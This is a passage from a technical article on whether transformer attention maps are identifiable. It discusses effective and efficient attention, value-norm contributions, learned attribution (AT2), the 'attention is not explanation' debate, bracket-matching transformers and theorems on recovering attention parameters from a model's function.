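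*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, by Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), gives a reason not to rely too heavily on rank. It proves that a head with fixed parameters can approximate any sparse map, meaning one with a limited number of nonzero weights in each row and column, if the input is chosen to produce that map. The required key size grows only with the logarithm of the text length. This also holds for causal attention. However, the theorem doesn't establish that a key size of 64 or 128 is enough. For one attended token per row in a text of 128,000 tokens, with every other weight below 1% of the main one, its formula gives a key size of about 21,000.

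Logits of rank 2 can approximate any map in which each token attends to one other token, whatever the length of the text. If each key consists of two numbers and the keys lie at different points on a circle, a query that points towards one key has a larger dot product with it than with any other. Making the query longer pushes the weight on that token towards one.

The drawback is that the logits must become very large. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) reports that when a model had to learn high-rank attention patterns, its logits grew during training with the length of the text. Doubling the attention dimension from 25 to 50 reduced the growth substantially. A small key size may thus make some maps hard to learn or numerically unstable even where it doesn't rule them out.

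### An encoder with larger value vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the model so that the output can determine the attention map without using the queries and keys. A standard transformer divides the hidden state's size among its heads, so with eight heads and a hidden state of 512 numbers, each value vector has 64 numbers. In their encoder, each head's value vectors have 512 numbers, and the layer adds the head outputs instead of joining them end to end. The inputs had at most 512 tokens, so the null space can be zero, although in practice it was zero only up to about 380 tokens.

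They compared the two designs on ten text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles, questions and pairs of sentences. With a key size of 64, the redesigned encoder was more accurate on all ten, by 0.4 to 7.4 percentage points. It may owe part of this advantage to having eight times as many parameters for computing values. The standard encoder also did worse as its keys got longer. On IMDB, its accuracy fell from 88.4% at a key size of 1 to 75.5% at 256. When each design uses its best key size, their accuracies are within one percentage point of each other on every dataset.

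Identifiability therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in these experiments. But the models had a single layer, were trained from scratch and only classified texts. The approach also doesn't scale to long contexts, because a text of 128,000 tokens would need value vectors with about 128,000 numbers in every head.

### Changing one query

Someone who asks what would have happened if "it" had attended elsewhere usually imagines changing only the query of "it" and keeping the keys and values of the earlier tokens fixed, rather than changing the queries and keys for the whole text. A test for this case follows from the attention formula.

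Let q be the query, and let kⱼ and vⱼ be the key and value of token j. The weights are

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d_k) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d_k)

If k̄ is the average key under these weights, a small change in the query changes each weight at the rate

∂aⱼ/∂q = aⱼ(kⱼ − k̄)/√d_k

A weight rises if its key fits the change in the query better than the average key does. The output is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, so its rate of change is

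∂o/∂q = (1/√d_k) Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ − v̄)(kⱼ − k̄)ᵀ

where v̄ is the average value. Subtracting v̄ makes no difference to the sum, because the terms aⱼ(kⱼ − k̄) add up to zero. The sum is the covariance between values and keys under the attention weights, a matrix with d_v rows and d_k columns. If its columns are independent (full column rank), every small change in the query changes the output, and no nearby query gives the same output with a different map. The map is then locally unique among those that some query can produce with these keys.

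The example with values 0, 2 and 1 shows both outcomes. Suppose first that the keys are 0, 0 and 1. The two distant tokens have the same key, so they always get equal weights, and by varying the query the head can produce every row in the family (0.2 + t, 0.2 + t, 0.6 − 2t) except its two ends. The covariance is zero throughout. Even a key size of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights are identifiable.

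With keys 0, 1 and 2, the two distant tokens have equal weights only when the query is zero, which gives every token a weight of one third. This is the only member of the family that the head can produce. The covariance at these weights is 1/3, so the map is locally unique by the test.

Local uniqueness doesn't rule out a very different attention map further away that gives the same output. For example, with the same keys and values, one query gives weights of about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46, and a larger query gives about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Both outputs are 1.1, but the mean attention distance is 0.75 for the first query and 0.15 for the second. The covariance is nonzero at both queries, so each map is locally unique.

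The test can also fail when the map is unique. If all the keys have the same dot product with some direction, moving the query in that direction adds the same amount to every score and leaves the weights unchanged. The columns of the value-key covariance matrix are then dependent, but only because several queries give the same map. An investigator can rule out this case by comparing the rank of that matrix with the rank of the keys' own covariance matrix. If the ranks are equal, the map is locally unique.

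The calculation is delicate when attention is concentrated on a few tokens (low entropy). If only three tokens have noticeable weight, the covariance matrix in practice has rank at most 2. Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, discuss the same effect in training, where low-entropy softmax attention reduces the rank of the gradients that pass back through a layer. For rows with concentrated attention, the permitted range is usually the better guide.

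The formula also helps to assess Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection, which lets the keys vary too. Suppose that keys and values both have size 64 and every row passes the test. If the keys shift slightly, each row's output shifts too, but a small adjustment to that row's query can restore it. In general, this gives a different map with the same output in every row, and its logits still have rank at most 64. For 128 tokens, the maps that such queries and keys can produce have 64 × (2 × 128 − 1 − 64) = 12,224 degrees of freedom. Keeping the outputs fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 conditions, which leaves 4,032 degrees of freedom in the map as a whole. Infinitely many alternative maps that queries and keys can produce can therefore exist in the setting of the IMDB test, but its random sampling could not have found them.

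With a key size of 32, the same count gives 7,136 degrees of freedom, fewer than the 8,192 conditions. Other attention weights may still produce the same output, but the count no longer guarantees that they exist. This fits the suggestion that shorter keys make the attention weights more identifiable, provided the key size is well below the value size.

### Keys and values in current designs

Keys and values have the same size in the original transformer and in BERT, but not in DeepSeek-V3. Its latent attention stores a compressed vector for each token and computes keys and values from it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each key also has a part that encodes the token's position, which the value lacks. The key's content part has 128 numbers and its position part has 64, so keys have size 192, while values have size 128.

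The covariance matrix of such a head has 128 rows and 192 columns, so at every point the query can move in at least 64 independent directions without changing the output to first order. If the text is long enough for the keys to vary in all 192 dimensions, moving in any of these directions changes the attention weights. Where the matrix has its full rank of 128, a 64-dimensional family of queries produces the same output with different maps. For these heads, the counterfactual fails for some nearby maps even if only one token's query changes.

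DeepSeek's next design, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), removed the difference in size by using a single vector, called an entry, as both key and value. The value-key covariance is then the covariance of the keys with themselves. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) sets out the underlying identity, in which the logarithm of the softmax denominator has the average key as its gradient and the covariance of the keys as its second derivative.

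This gives a stronger result than local uniqueness. With the entries fixed, no two queries can give the same output with different maps. Suppose the query moves in a straight line from one point to another. At each step, the output's movement along that line is proportional to the variance of the keys along it. This variance is positive unless all visible keys agree in that direction, in which case the weights don't change. So as long as the weights change, the output keeps moving the same way along the line and can't return to an earlier value.

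The guarantee covers only maps that some query can produce. Among all possible rows of weights, the count of free directions still applies. *DeepSeek-V4* increases that count by including a learned term in the softmax denominator. The weights on the entries can then sum to less than one, so the requirement that they sum to one no longer removes a free direction.

Sparse attention has the opposite effect, because it limits how many entries a row can include. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), each entry has 512 numbers. In most layers, a token attends to the 128 most recent tokens and to 512 entries that a separate component selects from the whole context. In the first two layers, a token attends only to those 128 recent tokens.

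| Layer | Key size | Value size | Entries in a row | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 512 tokens | 64 | 64 | 512 | 447 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 128,000 tokens | 192 | 128 | 128,000 | 127,871 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, most layers | 512 | 512 | 640 | 127, or 128 with the extra softmax term |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first two layers | 512 | 512 | 128 | 0 |

In the first two layers, the output can determine the attention map without any assumption about queries, as long as the 128 vectors are independent. In the other layers, the ambiguity stops growing once the text fills all 640 places, even in a context of a million tokens.

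These counts are for a fixed set of selected entries. If "letter" is not among the 512 entries selected for "it" and lies outside the window, its weight is exactly zero, and changing the query within the head can't raise it. Whether the head would have used "letter" then depends on the component that selects the entries. *DeepSeek-V4* also merges neighbouring tokens into single entries before attention, so even a uniquely determined weight may belong to a group of words that includes "letter" rather than to "letter" alone.

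## Choosing a corrected attention map

When part of an attention map has no effect on a head's output, researchers can remove that part before interpreting the map. Brunner and colleagues did this for BERT, and Naim and Asher later proposed a variant. Both methods produce one corrected row of weights for each head output, but this row may differ considerably from the one the head computed. Other methods keep the head's own weights and combine them with the lengths of the value vectors or with measurements of the effect of removing tokens.

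### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights a into two perpendicular parts. One part, a∥, lies in the null space of T, the matrix of the tokens' contributions, so it adds nothing to the output. They call the other part, a⊥, effective attention:

a = a∥ + a⊥, where a∥T = 0 and therefore a⊥T = aT

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, spell out the calculation:

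1. Factor the matrix by singular value decomposition, T = UΣWᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one, with one entry per token.
2. Take the columns u₁, …, u_k whose singular value is zero. They span the null space.
3. Project the row onto them: a∥ = Σⱼ (a·uⱼ)uⱼ.
4. Subtract the result: a⊥ = a − a∥.

For a long text, working with the remaining columns takes less computation. With 128,000 tokens and a value size of 128, at most 128 of the 128,000 columns are outside the null space. If U_r holds these columns, then a⊥ = aU_rU_rᵀ gives the same result.

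In a causal model, T must include only the tokens that the row can attend to. If the middle token in the invented head with values 0, 2 and 1 puts 0.5 on the first token and 0.5 on itself, its output is 1 and its effective attention is (0, 0.5). If T also included the third token, the projection would give (0, 0.4, 0.2), which puts a weight of 0.2 on a later token.

Effective attention weights can be negative, and a row doesn't have to sum to one. They are coefficients that reproduce the output, so an investigator can't read them as shares of attention.

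### What it changed in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. BERT's heads have a value size of 64. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, the null space was zero and the correlation between raw and effective attention was exactly 1. Above that length, the correlation fell as the text grew.

BERT's raw attention, averaged over heads, peaks on the classification token in the early layers, on the separators in the middle layers, and on periods and commas in the deep layers. In effective attention, the separator peak disappears, as does a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas still generally receive more effective attention than the classification token or the separators.

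Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4, on a passage about "military brats", the children of soldiers. The head's raw attention went mostly to the classification token, the separators and nearby words. In the effective map, the weight on the special tokens vanished, and the strongest link between different positions connected the verb "make" with a "them" 48 positions away. The object of "make" is a different "them", but Brunner and colleagues take both pronouns to refer to the same people. Because the link connects a verb with a pronoun, it suggests coreference only indirectly. The researchers warn that one "should not extrapolate too much from a single observation".

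The projection can also put weight on a token that the head ignored, which is another reason for caution. If the invented head attends only to the current token, its raw row is (0, 0, 1) but its effective row is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Anyone who finds a new long-distance link in an effective map should therefore check whether it had any weight in the raw map.

Sun and Marasović tested the idea on more data by fine-tuning BERT-base on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They used an existing image classifier to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes mostly come from attention to separators and other special tokens. On a task about whether one sentence follows logically from another, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 27.9% to 11.5% with effective attention, while the share with block patterns, in which tokens attend within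 their own sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. Block patterns also rose on the three other tasks with pairs of texts, but fell slightly on the single-sentence task.

Sun and Marasović also looked at what the classification token attends to in the last layer. With effective attention instead of raw attention, separators and punctuation lost weight on all tasks but one, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight. The classification token itself kept about the same weight, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example. They conclude that effective attention is better suited to finding linguistic features. The evidence is indirect, because the image classifier learned its categories from raw maps, which have no negative weights, and a block pattern doesn't show that a head detects a grammatical relation.

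### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher object that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative, and a mixture of tokens with negative weights makes little sense. They use the same kind of projection but add a column of ones to T, giving [T, 1]. The part they remove still has no effect on the output, but it must also sum to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to one. They call the result efficient attention. Two softmax rows have the same efficient attention exactly when they produce the same head output.

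Naim and Asher tested this on four text classification datasets: IMDB film reviews, AG News, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 20 Newsgroups. Their models had one attention layer between an encoder and a decoder and were not full transformers. They first replaced the raw weights with the efficient ones. The predictions hardly changed, with Wasserstein distances of 0.0016 to 0.0051. This distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. The two sets of weights give the same output by construction, so the small distances confirm that the calculation is numerically accurate.

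The second experiment used adversarial attention maps, which an algorithm constructs to differ from the model's own map while giving nearly the same prediction. Naim and Asher report that the original and adversarial maps have almost the same efficient attention, but one of their measures, an L2 distance, appears to conflict with this. The efficient maps differed by 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on the Sentiment Treebank and 0.33 on IMDB, while the predictions differed by only 0.009 to 0.067. On 20 Newsgroups the efficient maps differed by 0.70, but the predictions also differed more, by 0.167.

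A likely explanation is that different attention outputs can lead to similar predictions. The decoder turns a vector into the probability of a class, and many vectors can give the same probability. Efficient attention is identifiable from the head's output, but not necessarily from the model's prediction.

In the third experiment, Naim and Asher replaced the map A with 1 − A and computed the efficient attention of both. The predictions now differed by 0.06 to 0.18, which they take as evidence that different efficient maps lead to different predictions. But if a row of A has 100 weights that sum to 1, the same row of 1 − A sums to 99. Unless the weights are rescaled, this change in scale alone could alter the prediction, so the experiment is a poor test of what would happen if the model attended to another token.

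### Whether efficient attention can be negative

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention never has negative weights, which would make each row a probability distribution. The invented head with values 0, 2 and 1 provides a counterexample. Suppose it puts 0.98 on the farthest token and 0.01 on each of the others, so that its output is 0.03. The null space of [T, 1] consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −2). The dot product of the weights with this vector is 0.97 and its squared length is 6, so the projection gives

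(0.98, 0.01, 0.01) − (0.97/6) × (1, 1, −2) ≈ (0.818, −0.152, 0.333)

These weights sum to one and give the output 0.03, but the middle weight is negative. Softmax would produce the original row from scores of about 4.585, 0 and 0.

The proof uses induction on the number of tokens, and the two-token case is sound. Let the efficient weights be b and 1 − b, and the removed weights c and −c. The two parts are perpendicular, so c(2b − 1) = 0. Either c is zero and the row hasn't changed, or b is one half. Neither case gives a negative weight.

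The mistake is in the step from n tokens to n + 1. Naim and Asher write the last weight in terms of the others and then apply the result for n tokens to the first n weights. That result requires the n efficient weights to sum to one, the n removed weights to sum to zero, and the two sets to be perpendicular. None of these conditions holds in the counterexample, where the first two efficient weights sum to 0.667, the first two removed weights sum to 0.323, and their dot product is 0.108.

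Efficient attention still gives the same output, its rows still sum to one, and all softmax rows with the same output still share one corrected row. An investigator who needs a probability distribution can require non-negative weights from the start, an option Brunner and colleagues mention, and then find the row with the smallest sum of squares among all valid rows that give the output. In the counterexample, this row is (0.97, 0, 0.03).

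### What the projections recover

The difference between the methods is easiest to see when the head computes the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with an output of 1.

| Weights | Farthest token | Middle token | Current token | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Efficient attention | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

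The head puts three times as much weight on the current token as on the middle one. Effective attention puts half as much weight on the current token as on the middle one, and efficient attention weights all three tokens equally.

Each method chooses the row with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum norm) that gives the output. Effective attention chooses from all possible rows, and efficient attention from those that sum to one. Choosing the smallest is a convention, since many other rows give the same output. The rows (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) would have given the same effective attention and the same efficient attention as the raw row in the table, so the corrected row can't show which tokens the head used.

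The projections can change an attention row even when the rules of softmax allow only one. For an output of 2, the only valid row is (0, 1, 0), but effective attention changes it to (0, 0.8, 0.4) and efficient attention to about (−0.17, 0.83, 0.33).

This distortion becomes severe in long texts. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the effective weight left on that token, averaged over all possible choices of token, is the rank of T divided by the number of tokens. With a value size of 64, this average is at most 0.5 for 128 tokens. With a value size of 128, it is at most 0.001 for 128,000 tokens. Efficient attention is hardly better, since its matrix has only one more column. A head that attends to one distant token may therefore show almost no weight on it after correction. The permitted range of the raw weight is a better test of such a link.

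If an investigator wants a projection, which one to use depends on the model. BERT adds the same bias vector to every value vector. Softmax weights sum to one, so this only adds a constant to the head's output, which a bias after the attention step could also do. Effective attention still depends on the value bias. For example, adding 1 to the values 0, 2 and 1 changes the effective row in the table from (0, 0.4, 0.2) to about (0.14, 0.43, 0.29), while the efficient row stays the same. Efficient attention therefore has an advantage when the model uses ordinary softmax attention.

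Effective attention suits models such as DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS better, because a learned term in their softmax denominator lets the sum of a row's weights vary. Two rows with different sums can then give the same output, so efficient attention is no longer unique for a given output. For example, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) both give an output of 1 in the invented head and have the same effective attention, but the efficient attention of the second is (0.25, 0.35, 0.3), which differs from that of the first.

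### Weighing the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, took a different approach. They kept the head's own weights and measured the size of the vector that each token adds to the output:

contribution of token j = ‖aⱼTⱼ‖

Here Tⱼ includes the value bias. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and values of 0, 2 and 1, the contributions are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike the projections, these contributions describe the sum that the head computed. The same output of 1 can come from different contributions, since the row (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0, 1 and 0. This doesn't matter if the question is which tokens the head used.

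In 992 Wikipedia sequences, BERT put large weights on the classification token, separators, periods and commas, but these tokens contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German-to-English translation model, and these matched human annotations more closely when they were based on the contributions instead of the raw weights.

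They found a small contribution from the classification token, whereas Sun and Marasović found that the token kept its effective attention. Both findings can be true, because a token can contribute little and still keep its whole weight in effective attention. This happens if its value vector is short but points in a direction no other token shares, since the output then determines the token's weight exactly. This may explain the disagreement, although the studies also used differently trained versions of BERT and measured attention from different positions.

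Contribution sizes have limits too. Two large contributions in opposite directions cancel out, and a token with almost no contribution can still affect the others. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show this for the first token, the usual attention sink in current models. If its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

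output ≈ (1 − a_sink) × weighted average of the other value vectors

The weight on the sink therefore controls the size of the head's output. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the other weights keep their proportions, the output doubles. A map that leaves out the sink doesn't show this effect.

Fu and colleagues tested how much the first token's value vector matters by setting it to zero. In Qwen3-8B, doing this only in heads that gave the token more than 75% of their attention on average barely changed the mean score on nine benchmarks, at 70.38 compared with 70.36. Zeroing the vector in every head lowered the mean to 64.10 and reduced the score on the exam benchmark MMLU from 75.42 to 50.27. In Qwen3-14B, zeroing it in every head lowered the mean by only one point. An investigator can ignore the first token's value vector in heads that attend mostly to that token, but can't assume the same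 for all other heads.

Some models, such as Qwen3-Next, multiply each attention head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate. When comparing heads in such a model, the investigator should also multiply each head's contribution by its gate.

### Learning from removed tokens

Getting a single score for "letter" requires combining hundreds of attention maps, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared three common methods. The mean and the maximum over maps gave fairly similar scores, but both were almost unrelated (r² of at most 0.054) to scores from attention rollout, which combines the maps layer by layer and accounts for residual connections.

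Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data decide how to combine the maps. Their method, AT2, gives each head h in layer l a coefficient θₗₕ. The score of a source s, which may be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the head's total attention from the generated text to the source, averaged over the generated tokens. To learn the coefficients, they repeatedly masked a random half of the tokens in every layer and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible.

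Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 maskings each took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then took less than half the time of one run. Methods that mask tokens separately for each new text needed at least 32 runs to perform similarly. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 predicted the effects of masking better than average attention or gradients did. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from two passages among many irrelevant ones, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers.

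The learned coefficients don't support a general rule about depth. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large ones were concentrated in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly through the stack. Even in Phi-3.5-mini, they don't prove that the middle layers fetched the information. The masking hid each token from all layers at once, so it measured the token's total effect, including any effect relayed through other tokens. A head can also get a large coefficient because it attends to the same tokens as another head that fetches the information.

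Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that AT2 adds up the effects of separate tokens, so it misses interactions between them. Attention also reflects all the words the model considers likely, not only the one it produces. If "cat" and "dog" are both probable, the model may attend to evidence for both. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention doesn't store the attention weights, so the investigator has to recompute them.

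Masking can also miss passages that support an answer. If a model memorised a fact during training, removing a passage that states it may change nothing, so the passage gets a score near zero. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four other attribution methods before and after fine-tuning models on some of the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings of passages was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They did not test AT2, but it learns from the same kind of measurement. If Anna's story were a famous one, "letter" could get a low score because the model had already memorised what was in the drawer.

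## Comparing models that behave alike but attend differently

Calculating an alternative attention map shows how one head could have attended on one text. A stricter test is to compare whole models. If two models give the same answers on many texts but attend differently, the task doesn't require either pattern. Researchers first argued about this in 2019, over recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and later work found equally accurate transformers with very different attention maps. A theorem from October 2026 seems to contradict this, because it shows that a simplified transformer's complete input-output function almost always determines the attention in every layer.

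### Altering the attention of a trained model

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether a model's prediction would change if it attended to other words. Their main model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that here reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state hₜ for each word. One attention layer averages these states with weights αₜ, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, leaving out a constant, the predicted probability is

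p = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where sₜ = θ·hₜ

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and θ holds the final layer's weights. Two sets of attention weights that give the same weighted average of sₜ therefore give the same prediction. In a film review of 179 tokens, the average length in the IMDB dataset, the attention weights have 178 degrees of freedom, and the prediction fixes one of them.

In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that favoured "was" and led to the same probability. They looked for such alternatives in two ways, on tasks that included sentiment, news topics, hospital discharge summaries and question answering. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the prediction, which was 0.006 for this review. Then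 they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 if no token has weight in both sets.

For many texts, the search came close to 0.69. Shuffling also often had little effect, even where one word had a large weight. This is probably because each hidden state of an LSTM contains information from the whole review, so "was" can have almost the same sₜ as "waste". With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with gradient-based measures of importance. On IMDB, the rank correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the LSTM.

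Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words are usually enough to identify that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the model's prediction.

### Training a model to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new weights for each text separately. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

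They therefore trained a second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently. Its loss for each text was

loss = (difference in prediction) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ rewards different attention more strongly. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.905. The original scored 0.902. The average divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, not far below the maximum of 0.69. Trained models can therefore attend very differently and classify equally well, at least on this task. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but they also found that choosing weights text by text greatly exaggerates how easy it is.

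Some tasks hardly need learned attention. On two news datasets, a model with the same weight on every word scored within 0.01 of one with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points. Attention stayed much the same across runs on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but varied widely for discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. A large divergence in attention on those summaries is therefore weak evidence of deliberate manipulation.

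Their last test used a small network (an MLP) that sees each word without its context and combines its results for the words using fixed attention weights from another model. If those weights favour informative words, the small network should do well.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
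| MLP with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP with the original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP with the second LSTM's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDB, the second LSTM's attention was a worse guide than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry meaningful information about which words matter. But the test measures whether the attended words are informative on their own, not whether the model used those positions. A model that attends to "was" and gets the review's sentiment from the hidden state there would also fail, even though its attention map correctly shows which position it used.

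Two later papers found limits to training a second model to behave like the original but attend differently. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that copying the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes the second model towards the same attention patterns, which narrows the search for different ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Choosing an answer from many candidates probably constrains attention more than predicting a single probability does.

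### Transformers that match brackets

A recurrent network does much of its computation outside the attention layer, so these results may not carry over to transformers. Wen, Li and colleagues studied small transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), using bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "[()" the only valid closing bracket is "]". The opening bracket may be many tokens back, which makes this a long-range dependency with a known source.

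A simple program for matching brackets would keep the open ones on a stack, a list from which the newest item is removed first. Earlier researchers had reported the corresponding attention pattern, which puts the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention maps didn't show this pattern.

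The maps also differed between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured how much the maps differed on one test string by summing the squared differences between weights. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth. Much of the variation in the second layer's attention therefore seems to come from differences in the first layer's output.

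Their main theorem, which covers two-layer models with a fixed first layer of this kind, explains why so many attention patterns work. For such a model to predict optimally at every length, each matched pair of brackets must cancel out in the second layer's attention output. Otherwise, enough added pairs would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open. This balance condition is also sufficient, given suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough feed-forward network, and it doesn't require the head to concentrate on any particular bracket.

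Even equal weights on all tokens can satisfy it. In "[", let u be the value vector of "[" and w that of "(", and suppose that ")" has the value vector −w. The average is then

(u + w − w + w − w) / 5 = u/5

Layer normalization removes the effect of dividing by the length, and the feed-forward network can detect from u that a square bracket is open. The full construction also needs a start token and value vectors that depend on depth. Wen and colleagues trained models with equal attention weights, and they were more than 99% accurate. The prediction after "[" depends on a bracket four positions back, but the attention map gives that bracket no more weight than any other. Looking only for large weights would miss this dependency, however far back the bracket was.

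Inspecting a single weight matrix can be equally uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that one can approximate any two smaller transformers by setting weights in a large random transformer to zero, while keeping a chosen matrix identical in both pruned networks. Networks that share that matrix can therefore compute entirely different functions.

However, equal accuracy on short strings doesn't mean models compute the same function. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the trained models did noticeably worse, and models that violated the balance condition more tended to make more mistakes. Wen and colleagues then penalized models for changing a prediction when matched brackets were placed in front of the string. This reduced violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

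### Different weights, same attention

Before asking whether a complete function determines attention, one has to set aside differences in the parameters that never affect an attention map. A head computes queries and keys by multiplying hidden states by two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. Apart from the scaling factor, the score of token j for token i is

xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

Only the product of the two matrices matters. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all scores unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix G,

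(W_Q G)(W_K G⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that these are the only changes that preserve the product when the product's rank equals the key size. With a key size of 128, these changes account for 128² = 16,384 redundant degrees of freedom. That is about 1.6% of the query and key parameters if the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but it would be 50% for a single head with keys as long as the hidden state. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) therefore argues that dividing attention among smaller heads makes the parameters easier to identify.

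With several heads, more parameter changes leave the output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists reordering the heads, which changes only their numbering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a head can be split into two with the same attention map, each supplying part of the original output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) uses the same kind of redundancy to prove that a multi-head layer's outputs do not always determine its parameters.

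For a single layer, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that merging all heads with the same score matrix removes this last problem. The layer's function then determines the score matrices and value vectors of the merged heads. One summed output still cannot be divided among its heads, as the earlier result showed. But heads with different score matrices respond differently as the input changes, so the outputs for all possible inputs contain information that one output lacks.

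### When the whole function fixes the scores

Stacking layers adds another redundancy, since one layer can transform its output and the next can undo the transformation. Henry and colleagues avoid this by expressing every layer in the coordinates of the original input. Let Aᵢ be the product of the query and key matrices in layer i, and let Pᵢ₋₁ be the product of the value matrices in all earlier layers. The layer's effective score matrix is

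Mᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ᵀ Aᵢ Pᵢ₋₁

and the combined value map L is the product of all the value matrices. Henry and colleagues proved that a single softmax layer's function determines its score matrix and value map, unless the value map is zero. They conjectured that the same holds for almost all deep networks. As evidence, they counted the independent parameter directions of two-layer networks numerically, using three tokens and 250 random inputs, and the counts matched the prediction. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, still described the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem.

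In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) proved the conjecture for softmax and other analytic functions. The theorem covers stacks of single-head attention layers without a mask. It requires that L is not zero and that no Mᵢ is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose). If the network uses softmax, the last layer's matrix is exempt and can be anything. Under these conditions, which almost all choices of weights meet, the input-output function determines L and every effective score matrix exactly.

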